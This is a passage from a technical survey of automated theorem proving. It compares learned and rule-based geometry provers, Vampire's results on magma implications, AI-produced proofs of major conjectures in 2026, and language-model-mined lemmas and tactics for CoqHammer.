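| 1 to 3 | 161 | 118 | 127 | 141 | 149 |
| 3 to 4 | 112 | 44 | 62 | 87 | 93 |
| 4 to 5 | 71 | 13 | 13 | 29 | 36 |
| 5 to 6 | 43 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 to 7 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| All | 409 | 177 | 204 | 263 | 287 |

The random column and the first HAGeo column show results with up to 2,048 attempts per problem, roughly as many engine runs as AlphaGeometry made. The last column shows results with up to 8,192. All the systems ran on 64 processor cores, and AlphaGeometry also used a graphics processor for its language model.

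To fit these limits, AlphaGeometry kept only 16 sequences of points at a time instead of 512. It probably solved fewer problems as a result, but didn't lose most of its score. In Trinh and colleagues' tests, it solved 21 of the original 30 problems when it kept only eight sequences.

HAGeo had a faster and more capable engine than AlphaGeometry, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the heuristics. The results in the random column also come from HAGeo's engine, which makes them a better baseline. The heuristics solved 29% more problems than that baseline. With four times as many random attempts, the engine solved only 218 problems, so the heuristics helped much more than extra computing time. Running AlphaGeometry's language model with HAGeo's engine would show whether the model chooses points better than the heuristics do.

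HAGeo's success rate also falls steeply as problems get harder. Even with 8,192 attempts, it solved only nine of the 65 problems rated 5 or higher and two of the 22 in the hardest band.

### Learned systems that solve all 30

The first AlphaGeometry was no longer the strongest learned system when HAGeo appeared. TongGeometry, presented in *Proposing and solving olympiad geometry with guided tree search* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024), had already solved all 30 problems, taking at most 38 minutes on each with 32 cores and one consumer graphics card. It uses one language model to propose points and another to estimate how many steps remain. Without the second model, it solved 28.

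AlphaGeometry2, the successor to AlphaGeometry, also solved all 30. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses several language models based on Google's Gemini and runs different searches in parallel, which share the facts they have proved. Its readable symbolic engine is also much faster. In the worst case, AlphaGeometry's search for similar triangles grew with the eighth power of the number of points. The new engine computes a code for the shape of each triangle and looks for repeated codes. This and other changes made it more than 300 times faster.

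Like HAGeo's engine, it can work with two names for one point. Suppose lines a and b meet at X, and the program has to prove that X lies on a circle. It can instead add a point X′ where a meets the circle, and prove that X′ lies on b. Then X and X′ are both where a meets b, so they are the same point. This can be much easier than a direct proof because the engine has many rules about angles on a circle.

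AlphaGeometry2's language models depend heavily on search. When each model could make only its single most likely suggestion, the system solved two of the 26 problems that needed extra points in the diagram. With 32 varied suggestions but no further search, it solved nine.

A more recent system, Euclid-Omni, needed far less training. Li, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Euclid-Omni*, trained a language model on 100,000 synthetic problems, a thousandth of AlphaGeometry's number. The table compares what these systems solved on the 30 problems with and without extra points:

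| System | Rule engine alone | With extra points | How it chose the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | 14 | 25 | Language model |
| TongGeometry | 18 | 30 | Two language models |
| AlphaGeometry2 | 15 | 30 | Several language models |
| HAGeo's engine | 15 | 25 | At random |
| HAGeo | 15 | 28 | Written heuristics |
| Euclid-Omni | 16 | 22 | Language model |

HAGeo is two problems behind the best learned systems, a gap too small to mean much. But those systems have also been tested on harder sets. AlphaGeometry2 solved 42 of 50 problems that cover all IMO geometry from 2000 to 2024, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9. Duan and colleagues did not test HAGeo on the full set, though it solved the 2024 and 2025 geometry problems within 20 seconds each.

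Two later learned systems did slightly better on the 50 problems. Seed-Geometry, which *Seed-Prover* (2025) describes as a major redesign of TongGeometry, solved 43. InternGeometry, presented in *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2025), solved 44. Its language model reasons in ordinary language, proposes lemmas as well as points, and uses the rule engine's answers to plan its next proposal. InternGeometry had 256 attempts per problem, each with up to 200 such steps. It solved two hard problems, from 2018 and 2023, that AlphaGeometry2 had not solved.

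In *GenesisGeo*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) later trained a model with 2 billion weights on diagrams as well as text. It solved 278 of the 409 problems in HAGeo's own benchmark. That lies between HAGeo's scores of 263 and 287, and the computing budgets may differ, so the two systems are roughly level on this evidence.

### How weak baselines exaggerated the gap

In January 2024, AlphaGeometry solved 15 more problems out of 30 than Wu's method, and its language model seemed to account for the difference. Within three months, careful use of older tools cut the gap to four problems, and random points with a better engine later closed it. The older methods had trailed because they had received much less effort.

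The main results for three later learned systems, TongGeometry, AlphaGeometry2 and Euclid-Omni, show what their engines solve without extra points, but not what they would solve with random ones. The comparison with random points would be the most informative, because adding them took HAGeo's engine from 15 problems to 25. A gain over the engine alone is therefore weak evidence that a model chooses points well. Euclid-Omni's score of 22 seems less impressive beside HAGeo's 25, although the two engines differ in speed and rules.

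### Geometry proofs in Lean

Specialised geometry engines now also compete with general language models. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) reports that two such models, from Google and OpenAI, reached gold-medal level at the 2025 olympiad with proofs in ordinary language. Other models now write geometry proofs in Lean. This was impractical in 2024, when Lean's main library lacked basic notions such as incircles. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* gives this gap as the reason AlphaProof's developers left that year's geometry problem to AlphaGeometry2.

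*MechGeo* (Shen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with the algebraic approach Wu pioneered. The model plans a proof and turns suitable parts of it into polynomials. A computer algebra program then searches for multipliers that combine the assumptions into the desired equation. In the parallelogram example, the multipliers 1 and −1 combine the two assumptions into p·(r − 2y) = 0. Lean then only has to multiply out the expressions and compare them.

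Most of MechGeo's proofs depended on external algebra programs. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, it proved 73 of 231 statements, but only 29 without those programs, and 19 when it also lost the tools that turn geometry into polynomials. The language model made the algebra easier by splitting problems up. For one problem from 2008, it replaced 16 equations in 22 unknowns with eight systems of at most ten unknowns each, which avoids much of the polynomial growth that makes Wu's method run out of memory.

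A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, raised the total to 175, so better language models still make a large difference even with the same algebra available.

MechGeo also showed that people easily overlook the exceptions that Wu's method identifies. Of 43 past IMO problems that it translated into Lean, 14 became false statements, typically because a condition was missing. One allowed the parallelogram to be flat, the case r = 0 in the example above. Experts repaired the 14 statements, and MechGeo then proved all of them. In a larger set, MechGeo found counterexamples to 22 of the 157 translations that three experts had judged faithful.

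### Why geometry suits written rules

Geometry's greatest advantage for automated proving is probably the drawing. If a point lies on a circle to many decimal places in a drawing with random measurements, it almost certainly lies on that circle in every such drawing. A program can therefore reduce a thousand candidates to a short list before proving anything. First-order provers have no comparably fast test for which unprocessed clauses will matter.

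Unlike many first-order searches, the rule engine also stops, because it soon derives every fact it can about a fixed set of points. A bad guess at an extra point therefore takes only seconds to test, and a program can try thousands of them. In theory, Wu's method could decide all 30 of the original problems without extra points, given enough time and memory, but no such method exists for number theory as a whole.

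Another advantage is that even hard geometry problems may need very few extra points. TongGeometry needed its second model to solve the last problem of 2008, one of the two hardest in the set of 30. HAGeo proved it by adding two points, both feet of perpendiculars. Problems outside geometry offer less guidance. In the 1988 Putnam problem about xy + xz + yz + 1, for example, no diagram narrows down the choice of x, y and z.

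The selection of problems also helps. Olympiad geometry often involves unexpected coincidences, such as three lines through one point, which HAGeo's heuristics look for. The benchmarks also leave out geometry that the provers' languages can't express. AlphaGeometry's language covered 66% of the IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, and AlphaGeometry2's covers 88%. The remaining 12% involve inequalities, nonlinear equations, solid figures or an arbitrary number of points.

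## Open problems in mathematics, 2024 to 2026

In olympiad geometry, written heuristics nearly match the best learned systems. The gaps are wider on previously unanswered questions. Provers with readable search can settle almost all of a family of 22 million small algebra questions, and language models gave little help with them in 2024 and 2025. In autumn 2026, however, language models proved a series of famous conjectures, and no readable prover has a comparable result.

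### Twenty-two million questions about one operation

Terence Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024 to try out new ways for mathematicians to work with machines. The project concerns magmas, which are sets with a single operation, x·y, that takes two elements and gives a third. An equational law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x·y = y·x.

There are 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times, counting laws as the same if they differ only in variable names or the order of the two sides. The project's question for each ordered pair of different laws was whether every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second, which gives 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions.

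Here is one with the answer yes. Suppose a magma obeys

y·((z·w)·(y·x)) = x.

If a binary operation satisfies y·((z·w)·(y·x)) = x for all elements, it also satisfies y·(u·(y·x)) = x. By the first law, every element x is the product of y and some other element. Any element u can therefore be written as a product z·w, and the second law follows. The theorem prover Vampire found this proof by combining the first law with itself once.

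To show that one law doesn't imply another, someone has to find a magma that obeys the first and breaks the second. For example, x·y = y·x doesn't imply (x·y)·z = x·(y·z). The average of two numbers is the same in either order, but averaging 0 with 0 and then the result with 4 gives 2, while averaging 0 with the average of 0 and 4 gives 1.

The participants answered the last question on April 14, 2025, and proved every answer in Lean, as Bolan, Breitner and colleagues (2025) report in *The Equational Theories Project*. About 37% of the implications are true. Many follow from others, since if A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C. Reversing the order of multiplication throughout a true implication also gives a true one. As a result, only 10,657 true implications needed a direct proof.

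### Which tools did what

Provers found most of the direct proofs. The participants mainly used Vampire and Prover9, and scripts turned the output into Lean code so that nobody had to trust the provers. The true implications were easy for readable search. With its default settings, the 2009 version of Prover9 can derive all the consequences of any one law within a second, except for two laws and their mirror images.

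Refuting the false implications took more varied methods. Programs tried all small multiplication tables, and then operations of the form x·y = ax + by, which include the average. Some implications fail only in infinite magmas, and people refuted many of these with a greedy construction, which fills in an infinite multiplication table one entry at a time, following rules chosen so that no new entry can break the law. Perhaps two dozen implications each needed its own delicate construction. The hardest took several months to refute, and the refutation is more than 4,000 lines of Lean.

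People also made the programs much faster by doing a little algebra first. One question was whether x = (y·y)·(x·(y·x)) implies x = x·(x·(x·x)). Mace4, a companion to Prover9 that searches for finite counterexamples, took two and a half minutes to rule out counterexamples with ten elements and more than seven hours to rule out those with eleven. Under the first law, every x is y·y times something, so multiplying by y·y on the left reaches every element. In a finite magma, this multiplication therefore can't give the same result for two different elements. Adding this fact to the input cut the search for eleven elements to under five minutes, and adding another known consequence cut it to under a second. The smallest counterexamples have 15 elements. Before the participants learned to use the tools this well, they had constructed one with 232 elements by theory.

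Provers also helped with these constructions. Someone looking for a counterexample may want to assume it has a convenient property, such as an element that leaves all others unchanged. They can use a prover to check whether the law and the property together imply the unwanted conclusion. A proof rules the property out, but if a long search finds none, the property is worth trying. Participants ran such checks for 20 minutes with Prover9 and about 17 with Vampire before they built one of the infinite counterexamples.

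Language models contributed much less, although some participants had hoped they would write many of the proofs. They helped write code for the project's websites and complete lines of Lean. ChatGPT once guessed a complete set of rewrite rules for a law, which settled every implication from that law. Bolan and colleagues found that on most of the hard cases, the models produced no ideas the participants hadn't already had. The participants used public models from 2024 and early 2025, which were far weaker than those of late 2026.

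A small neural network did surprisingly well at a different task, predicting the answers to unseen questions. It was 99.7% accurate after training on 60% of the questions and 99.3% accurate after training on only 1%. But its predictions are not proofs, and an error rate of 0.3% over the whole project would mean about 66,000 wrong answers.

### Vampire without the people

In August 2025, after the project ended, Janota tested how much of it Vampire could have done alone. The test ran Vampire on every pair separately, without deducing any answer from the others. Vampire alternated between looking for a proof and looking for a finite counterexample, first briefly and then for up to ten minutes per attempt.

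| Implications | Total | Settled by Vampire |
|---|---|---|
| True | 8,173,585 | 8,173,585 |
| False | 13,855,357 | 13,854,295 |

Vampire proved all but 2,390 of the true implications in the brief first attempts. It left 1,062 false ones undecided, less than one in ten thousand. Of these, 310 have only infinite counterexamples, which a search through finite tables can't find. The rest have finite counterexamples, so better search by readable methods might still settle them.

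Vampire 5.0.0, a transparent reasoner with no neural networks, settled 99.995% of a large family of research questions. Most of the questions were easy, though, and few people had ever thought about any particular one. In this experiment, people contributed nothing essential to proving the true statements, given a good prover and enough computing time, but they supplied the counterexamples that finite search missed.

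The only question the project left open, apart from its mirror image, is whether x = y·(x·((y·x)·y)) implies x = ((x·x)·x)·x in every finite magma. The participants suspect that it doesn't. Provers appeared to prove the implication during the project, but people had misplaced a "for all" in the input.

Longer laws were also much harder. In a side project, participants looked for single laws that describe division in a group and use the operation at most eight times. Filters cut about 298 million laws to 213 candidates. Prover9 proved that 179 of them work, and some of these proofs took 20 times as long as checking all eight million true implications of the main project. For 13 candidates, runs of up to ten hours found neither a proof nor a counterexample, even among finite magmas.

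### The proofs of autumn 2026

Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), published in April, described AI results on a par with work in professional journals but no single great breakthrough. That changed within months. In September, OpenAI's internal model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", so that the speed of a fluid becomes infinite. Scientific American reports that the proof was certified in Lean. Six further results show how varied the solved problems were:

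| Problem | Answer | Announced in 2026 | System | Formal proof checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | True | October 6 | Internal OpenAI model | Yes |
| Local smoothing conjecture | True | October 26 | OpenAI models | Yes |
| Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture | True | Early November | Physical Superintelligence's system with an internal Claude model | Yes |
| Riemann hypothesis | True | November 20 | Claude, guided by Levent Alpöge | Yes |
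| Polynomial Hirsch conjecture | False | November 24 | OpenAI model | Yes |
| Invariant subspace problem | No | December 2 | Internal Anthropic model | Yes |

The local smoothing conjecture, posed in 1991, states a limit on how sharply waves can focus. It implies the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, which people had proved only up to dimension three. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the manuscripts in this release "raw research data" and describes how outside experts organised groups to understand them.

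The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose variables are 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. Under the conjecture, if the value of such a polynomial varies substantially, at least one variable has a noticeable influence on it. The proof shows that this influence is at least roughly 1/d⁶, where d is the polynomial's degree. It follows that on most random inputs to a yes-or-no question, a quantum computer can't find the answer by reading enormously less of the input than a classical computer would need to. *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that specialists have already understood the proof and written an exposition.

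The other two results are counterexamples. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture held that a fairly short path of edges joins any two corners of a polyhedron, even in very high dimensions. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!*, calls it one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space maps some smaller, nontrivial closed subspace into itself. The blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* (2026) describes a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that constructs an operator with no such subspace.

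The October 6 release gives some idea of how often such attempts succeed. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 results from about 4,000 problems tried, a success rate of about 9%. Only 78 were counterexamples. Each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate at $100 to $1,000. Of the results, 42% had complete Lean certificates. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes all the results to one internal model. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs and repaired 14 others.

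### A new code for unique games

In a unique game, each variable must get one of k colours, and each rule links two variables so that the colour of one determines the colour of the other. For example, if there are three variables and two colours, and each pair of variables must have different colours, at most two of the three rules can hold. When all the rules can hold together, a solution is easy to find by colouring one variable and following the rules from there.

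In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed that the problem becomes very hard as soon as a few rules have to fail. He conjectured that, for any small ε and enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish games in which a share 1 − ε of the rules can hold at once from games in which at most a share ε can. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a SAT formula has a solution.

The conjecture matters because it has implications for other problems, such as Max Cut. The task in Max Cut is to divide the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. A known method always reaches about 87.8% of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any higher percentage is NP-hard.

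Hardness proofs in this area often replace each colour with a codeword, a long string of bits that can be tested by reading only a few of them. In the standard "long code", the codeword for colour i has one entry for every string of k bits, and the entry is the i-th bit of that string. A noise test then works as follows:

1. Pick a random string of k bits.
2. Make a copy in which each bit flips with a small probability, such as 1%.
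3. Check whether the codeword has the same entry for both strings.

For a genuine codeword, the entries differ 1% of the time. For a fake whose entries are the majority vote of all k bits, they differ about 6% of the time when k is large, so the test can tell the two apart. But the long code is unwieldy because it has 2^k entries, and researchers had also developed a "short code" with fewer.

OpenAI's proof uses neither. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the conjecture for years, read the paper on the night of its release. In messages quoted in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), she wrote that it contains "a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a recursive construction. The paper also proves the best possible hardness results for Max Cut and many related problems without going through unique games.

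The model therefore supplied a new mathematical object that an expert on the problem didn't recognise, rather than just assembling known steps in a new order. Moshkovitz also found the paper so badly written that it was impossible to read without help from an AI, and still thought that a proof with a more natural code might exist. People had been making their own progress, and according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

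### Seventeen million lines for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis says that all the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line. The positions of these zeros control how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Human guidance played a larger part in the claimed proof than in OpenAI's October release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with Claude repeatedly over months, while most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

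Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, about 17 million lines of it, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in Lean's main library. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains that the need for such a checker had become more urgent that year, after AI models turned out to be very good at finding bugs in proof checkers.

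On November 25, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version with about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. Even so, nobody could yet explain the whole argument. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) is a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality about prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen statements that it takes from the Lean code without proof. The proof can thus be checked as well as any in mathematics, but the search that produced it is unreadable, and people are only beginning to understand why it succeeded.

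### What readable provers have to set against this

No prover with a fully readable search has a result comparable to these. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture is still the best-known success in first-order logic, and it settled a question about three short equations. SAT solvers have settled several well-known combinatorial problems, but only after people had reduced each one to a finite formula. Vampire's results on magmas are impressive for their number, and each starts from a single equation.

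This comparison is between track records, not runs on the same problems. A first-order prover can't start on the Unique Games Conjecture until somebody translates the statement and a large body of background theory into the prover's formal language. But this requirement also partly explains the gap.

### Counting the search space

If a prover has b choices at each step and the shortest proof has n steps, a search without guidance may have to try about b^n sequences. With ten choices and 20 steps, that is 10^20 sequences, which would take about three million years at a million per second. A guide that reliably narrows the ten choices at each step to two leaves 2^20 sequences, or about a million, which would take about a second.

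A good lemma can help in a similar way. If someone knows a statement exactly halfway through the 20 steps, the prover can run two searches of ten steps each, with 2 × 10^10 sequences in total, and finish in under six hours.

Vampire keeps each clause it derives and can use it in many places, so it doesn't try whole sequences one by one. The figures overstate its work for this reason, although its store of clauses also grows explosively. They still help explain why Vampire can prove every true implication about magmas, where many proofs are short, but would struggle with an argument that takes 76,000 lines even with all its lemmas in place.

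### Why lemmas are so powerful

Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. Gerhard Gentzen proved in the 1930s that any proof in pure first-order logic can be rewritten without cuts. But in 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently found families of theorems for which removing the cuts makes proof length grow faster than any exponential tower of fixed height, such as 2^n, 2^(2^n) or 2^(2^(2^n)).

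An example in the spirit of Orevkov's shows how this happens. Suppose that 0 is "good" and that whenever x is good, so is x + 1. The task is to prove that 2^65,536 is good. Applying the rule one step at a time takes 2^65,536 steps. A resolution prover can combine the rule with itself to get "if x is good, so is x + 2", then the same for 4, 8 and so on. That is a huge improvement, but it still takes 65,536 doublings. A person can do it in a few dozen lines:

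1. Call x "strong" if adding 2^x to any good number gives another good number.
2. Then 0 is strong, because 2^0 = 1. If x is strong, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice.
3. Strong numbers therefore obey the same two rules as good ones. Call x "very strong" if adding 2^x to any strong number gives another strong number. The argument in step 2 works again, and it can be repeated for as many levels as necessary.
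4. Go up six levels, where 0 qualifies as always. Going back down, 1 belongs to the fifth level, 2 to the fourth, 4 to the third and 16 to the second. The first level is that of the strong numbers, and it contains 65,536. Since 0 is good, 0 + 2^65,536 is good as well.

Each extra level costs a few more lines and adds another exponential to the number reached.

Provers such as Vampire don't normally introduce lemmas of this kind. They do derive general facts, like "if x is good, so is x + 2", but every "for all" in a clause stands at the front. The definition of "strong" has a "for all" inside it, so the prover can't express step 2 as a clause unless it has a name for that property. Provers name parts of formulas they already have, and AVATAR names parts of clauses, but neither technique introduces a new property for its potential usefulness.

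A user can type in the definition of "strong", and Vampire can then work with it. Winker's lemma similarly gave EQP an easier target. A language model, by contrast, has learned from a vast amount of mathematical writing full of lemmas and definitions, and it can propose any statement that the language can express.

Statman and Orevkov chose their theorems to make the difference in proof length with and without lemmas as large as possible, and nobody knows how much longer proofs of typical theorems would become without lemmas. Their result shows that any prover, learned or not, sometimes needs to guess good lemmas, but it doesn't show that the guesses must come from a neural network.

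### New definitions and large libraries

Much of the difficulty in a proof can lie in finding the right definition, as with the new code in the Unique Games proof. Once the code is defined, researchers can use a prover to check its properties. But there are infinitely many possible definitions, and the axioms don't indicate which will help. HAGeo could identify promising points from a drawing, but researchers have no equally quick test for promising definitions in complexity theory.

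Automated search can find new objects when there is a way to score them. Ju and Dong's review discusses FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluator scores what the programs construct. These systems have improved records in combinatorics, such as a bound on how many equal spheres can touch another of the same size in 11 dimensions. But in May 2026 Ju and Dong still called the discovery of unifying ideas an open frontier, because such ideas are hard to score. Finding a code that makes a famous proof work is at least a step toward discovering them.

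Modern theorems also rest on a great deal of earlier mathematics. Rubinstein found that the Riemann proof and its companion theorems depend on 1,484,729 declarations in Lean, which is most of the size of a large library. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying in Quanta that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. A magma problem gives the prover one axiom, while a theorem in number theory may need library facts that share no symbols with the goal.

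### Whether learning is always needed

Hard mathematics does not always need learned guidance, despite the autumn proofs. The magma implications were open questions, and readable search proved all the true ones. Learning may still be needed for deep theorems in large theories. As of 2026, only systems built on language models have produced such proofs, which is strong evidence about the current state of the field but weaker evidence about what is possible.

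Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) argues more broadly that chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision all followed the same pattern. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into their systems, which helped for a while, but general methods that could exploit more computing power later overtook those systems. Mathematics in 2026 seems to fit this pattern well.

However, Sutton names learning and search as two general methods that keep improving with more computing power. One of his main examples is Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997 by massive search. SAT solvers belong to the same tradition. Sutton also warns against rules that copy human understanding, but readable rules need not do this. Machine-built strategy schedules, for example, are readable but contain hardly any human insight into mathematics.

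Chess after Deep Blue better supports the case for learning. Programmers spent decades refining readable rules for judging a position, such as how much a safe king or a pair of bishops is worth, and a neural network beat those rules within months. The developers of Stockfish, a leading open-source program, added a small network for this task in 2020. By their account, the new version typically won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor. In 2024 they removed the hand-written evaluation.

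But the network replaced only Stockfish's hand-written evaluation of positions. Stockfish still uses mostly written rules to decide which moves to examine and how deeply. Its early networks also learned from the readable system, because they were trained on judgements Stockfish had reached by searching with the hand-written evaluation. And although one network beat the best rules people had found, better rules may still exist. In olympiad geometry, AlphaGeometry's language model also looked indispensable until HAGeo appeared.

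Proving that readable search can't work would be very hard. Checking a given proof is quick, so finding a proof of at most n lines is the kind of problem that P versus NP is about. If P equals NP, a single program could find such proofs in a time that grows only as a fixed power of n, although it might still be too slow to use. Showing that no program can do this would prove that P and NP are different. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI proved VP≠VNP, a related statement about calculations with addition and multiplication. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, calls it a "warmup" for P versus NP, which these proofs don't settle.

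Some limits on search that researchers had assumed have also turned out to be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis says, roughly, that solving a SAT formula takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case, even if each clause has only three literals. On October 26, OpenAI announced that the hypothesis is false.

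## Readable heuristics mined or written by machine, 2025 to 2026

Since 2025, several groups have used language models to write lemmas, tactics or solver code in advance, then searched for proofs without running the model. The result is still a transparent reasoner, even if people didn't write all its rules. The gains so far are modest, and they come from routine theorems in software verification and from SAT competition problems, not from problems comparable to the famous conjectures of autumn 2026.

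### Learning before the search

The scheme usually has five stages:

1. The developers collect examples, such as old proofs or formulas with known answers.
2. A language model studies them and writes something reusable, such as a lemma, a tactic or a new version of a solver.
3. Ordinary programs test the result. For example, a proof assistant checks a lemma's proof, and a compiler rejects broken code.
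4. The developers add whatever survives to a conventional prover.
5. The prover works on new problems without the model.

The model's mistakes do limited harm, because a false lemma fails at stage 3 and a useless one only slows the prover down. The scheme also avoids the overhead of running a network during the search, which matters most for provers as fast as SAT solvers.

### Lemmas for CoqHammer

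A language model often takes a step in a proof without explaining it, such as rewriting a + b + c as c + b + a. Fang, Sun and Xiong (2025), in *Proof Strategy Extraction from LLMs for Enhancing Symbolic Provers*, treated such steps as lemmas that a conventional prover might lack. In their system, Strat2Rocq, Claude 3.7 Sonnet proves a known theorem in ordinary language, then restates the steps as general lemmas and proves them in Rocq, with up to eight rounds of repair. The system adds these lemmas to the facts that CoqHammer, the hammer for Rocq, can use.

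One of the mined lemmas says only that x¹ = x. Claude had used it while proving that x² = x·x. It helps with a harder theorem about any multiplication that is associative and has a neutral element:

x·xⁿ = xⁿ·x

The textbook proof uses induction on n, which CoqHammer can't do. With the new lemma, CoqHammer can write x as x¹ on both sides. Existing theorems then reduce the goal to x^(1+n) = x^(n+1), which holds because 1 + n = n + 1. About 43% of Strat2Rocq's gain came from theorems that people had originally proved by induction.

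The test used 2,394 theorems from four Rocq projects, including CompCert, a verified C compiler. CoqHammer proved 880 of them unaided and 998 with the mined lemmas, a gain of 13.4%. It proved 987 with lemmas from OpenAI's o3-mini instead, and 1,019 with both sets, so the two models contributed partly different lemmas.

Fang and colleagues never tested on a theorem they had mined, but the mining and test theorems came from the same projects, which probably helped a great deal. In a later test, a rebuilt Strat2Rocq mined 2,977 lemmas from Rocq's standard library instead. With these lemmas, CoqHammer proved 1,595 of 6,199 theorems from the same four projects, up from 1,592 without them. It proved 50 more theorems from CompCert but 47 fewer from the other three projects. CoqHammer selects 1,024 facts for each goal, however many are available, so the new lemmas may have crowded out more useful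 ones.

### Tactics that transfer better

That later test appears in Fang, Yao and Xiong (2026), *A Learning Method for Symbolic Systems Using Large Language Models*, which introduces a successor, LLM2Ltac, that mines tactics instead of lemmas. A lemma applies only to goals of a particular form, while a tactic such as "do induction, then simplify" can apply almost anywhere.

A language model reads an existing Rocq proof, explains what each step does, describes a general strategy in words, and writes it in Ltac, Rocq's tactic language. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced 35,408 tactics from 11,725 standard-library theorems. Only 13,174 of them compiled, even with up to three repairs each.

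The next filter tried every remaining tactic at 93,424 points inside proofs from a separate algebra library. It kept the 2,025 tactics that changed the goal without an error at 10% or more of these points, but not at every one. A tactic that works everywhere usually does something trivial, such as giving an existing term a new name. The filter doesn't check whether a change brings the proof closer to completion, but CoqHammer proved 1,972 of the test theorems with the filtered tactics, compared with 1,708 with all the tactics that compiled.

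One mined tactic checks whether the goal begins with "for all" and a number, a list or another kind of object. If so, it does induction on that object, simplifies, and tries to finish with basic reasoning about equality. The model generated it from a one-line proof about binary numbers. The tactic later helped prove a theorem about infinite trees, that two trees with the same structure and labels have the same label at the end of any path. A path is a finite list of left and right turns, so induction applies to it, and CoqHammer could prove the remaining goals.

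When CoqHammer fails on a goal, LLM2Ltac finds the 20 library theorems with the most similar wording, applies the tactics mined from them, and calls CoqHammer again on the resulting goals. It repeats this until it finds a proof or ten minutes have passed. It proved 1,972 theorems, 23.9% more than the 1,592 that CoqHammer proved alone.

Mining with DeepSeek cost $108.93, or about 29 cents for each additional theorem proved in the test, and using the tactics afterward required no further model fees. Mining with GPT-5.2 cost 13 times as much and produced nearly three times as many usable tactics, but those tactics led to slightly fewer proofs (1,950). Fang and colleagues suggest that a larger collection makes it harder to retrieve the right tactic.

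The comparison with plain CoqHammer favors the mined tactics. A single call to CoqHammer had 20 seconds, while the extended system could call it repeatedly for up to ten minutes. The weaker result with unfiltered tactics shows that extra time doesn't explain the whole gain. But the evaluation doesn't include a short hand-written script that tries induction on each variable, simplifies and calls CoqHammer again. The mined tactic for infinite trees does little more than that. In olympiad geometry, the similarly simple baseline of adding points at random matched AlphaGeometry's reported score, so a few stock tactics might account for much of LLM2Ltac's gain too.

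### Running the language model directly

Both Rocq studies also ran a language model on the theorems themselves. In the second, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 inside the coding agent Claude Code, with ten minutes per theorem. It tried 200 theorems, 50 from each project. CoqHammer's success rates on the full test imply the two approximate figures in the table:

| What ran on the theorems | Strat2Rocq study, of 2,394 | LLM2Ltac study, of 200 |
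|---|---|---|
| CoqHammer | 880 | about 68 |
| CoqHammer with mined lemmas or tactics | 998 | about 84 |
| Language model | 1,128 | 71 |
| Language model and CoqHammer | 1,401 | 101 |
| Language model, CoqHammer and mined lemmas or tactics | 1,457 | 111 |

In the first study, the mined lemmas closed a little under half the gap between CoqHammer and the model they came from. In the second, CoqHammer with mined tactics did better than Claude Code. A separate trial on 200 theorems chosen in the same way gave 85 for the mined tactics, close to the estimate. The time limit probably held Claude Code back, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger, so this is weak evidence that mined tactics can compete with a language model today. It does show that they can be competitive within ten minutes on an ordinary processor.

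The combined systems did best in both studies. Mined tactics also reduced the text that Claude Code had to process by 10.5%, compared with Claude Code paired with plain CoqHammer, because CoqHammer proved more goals itself.

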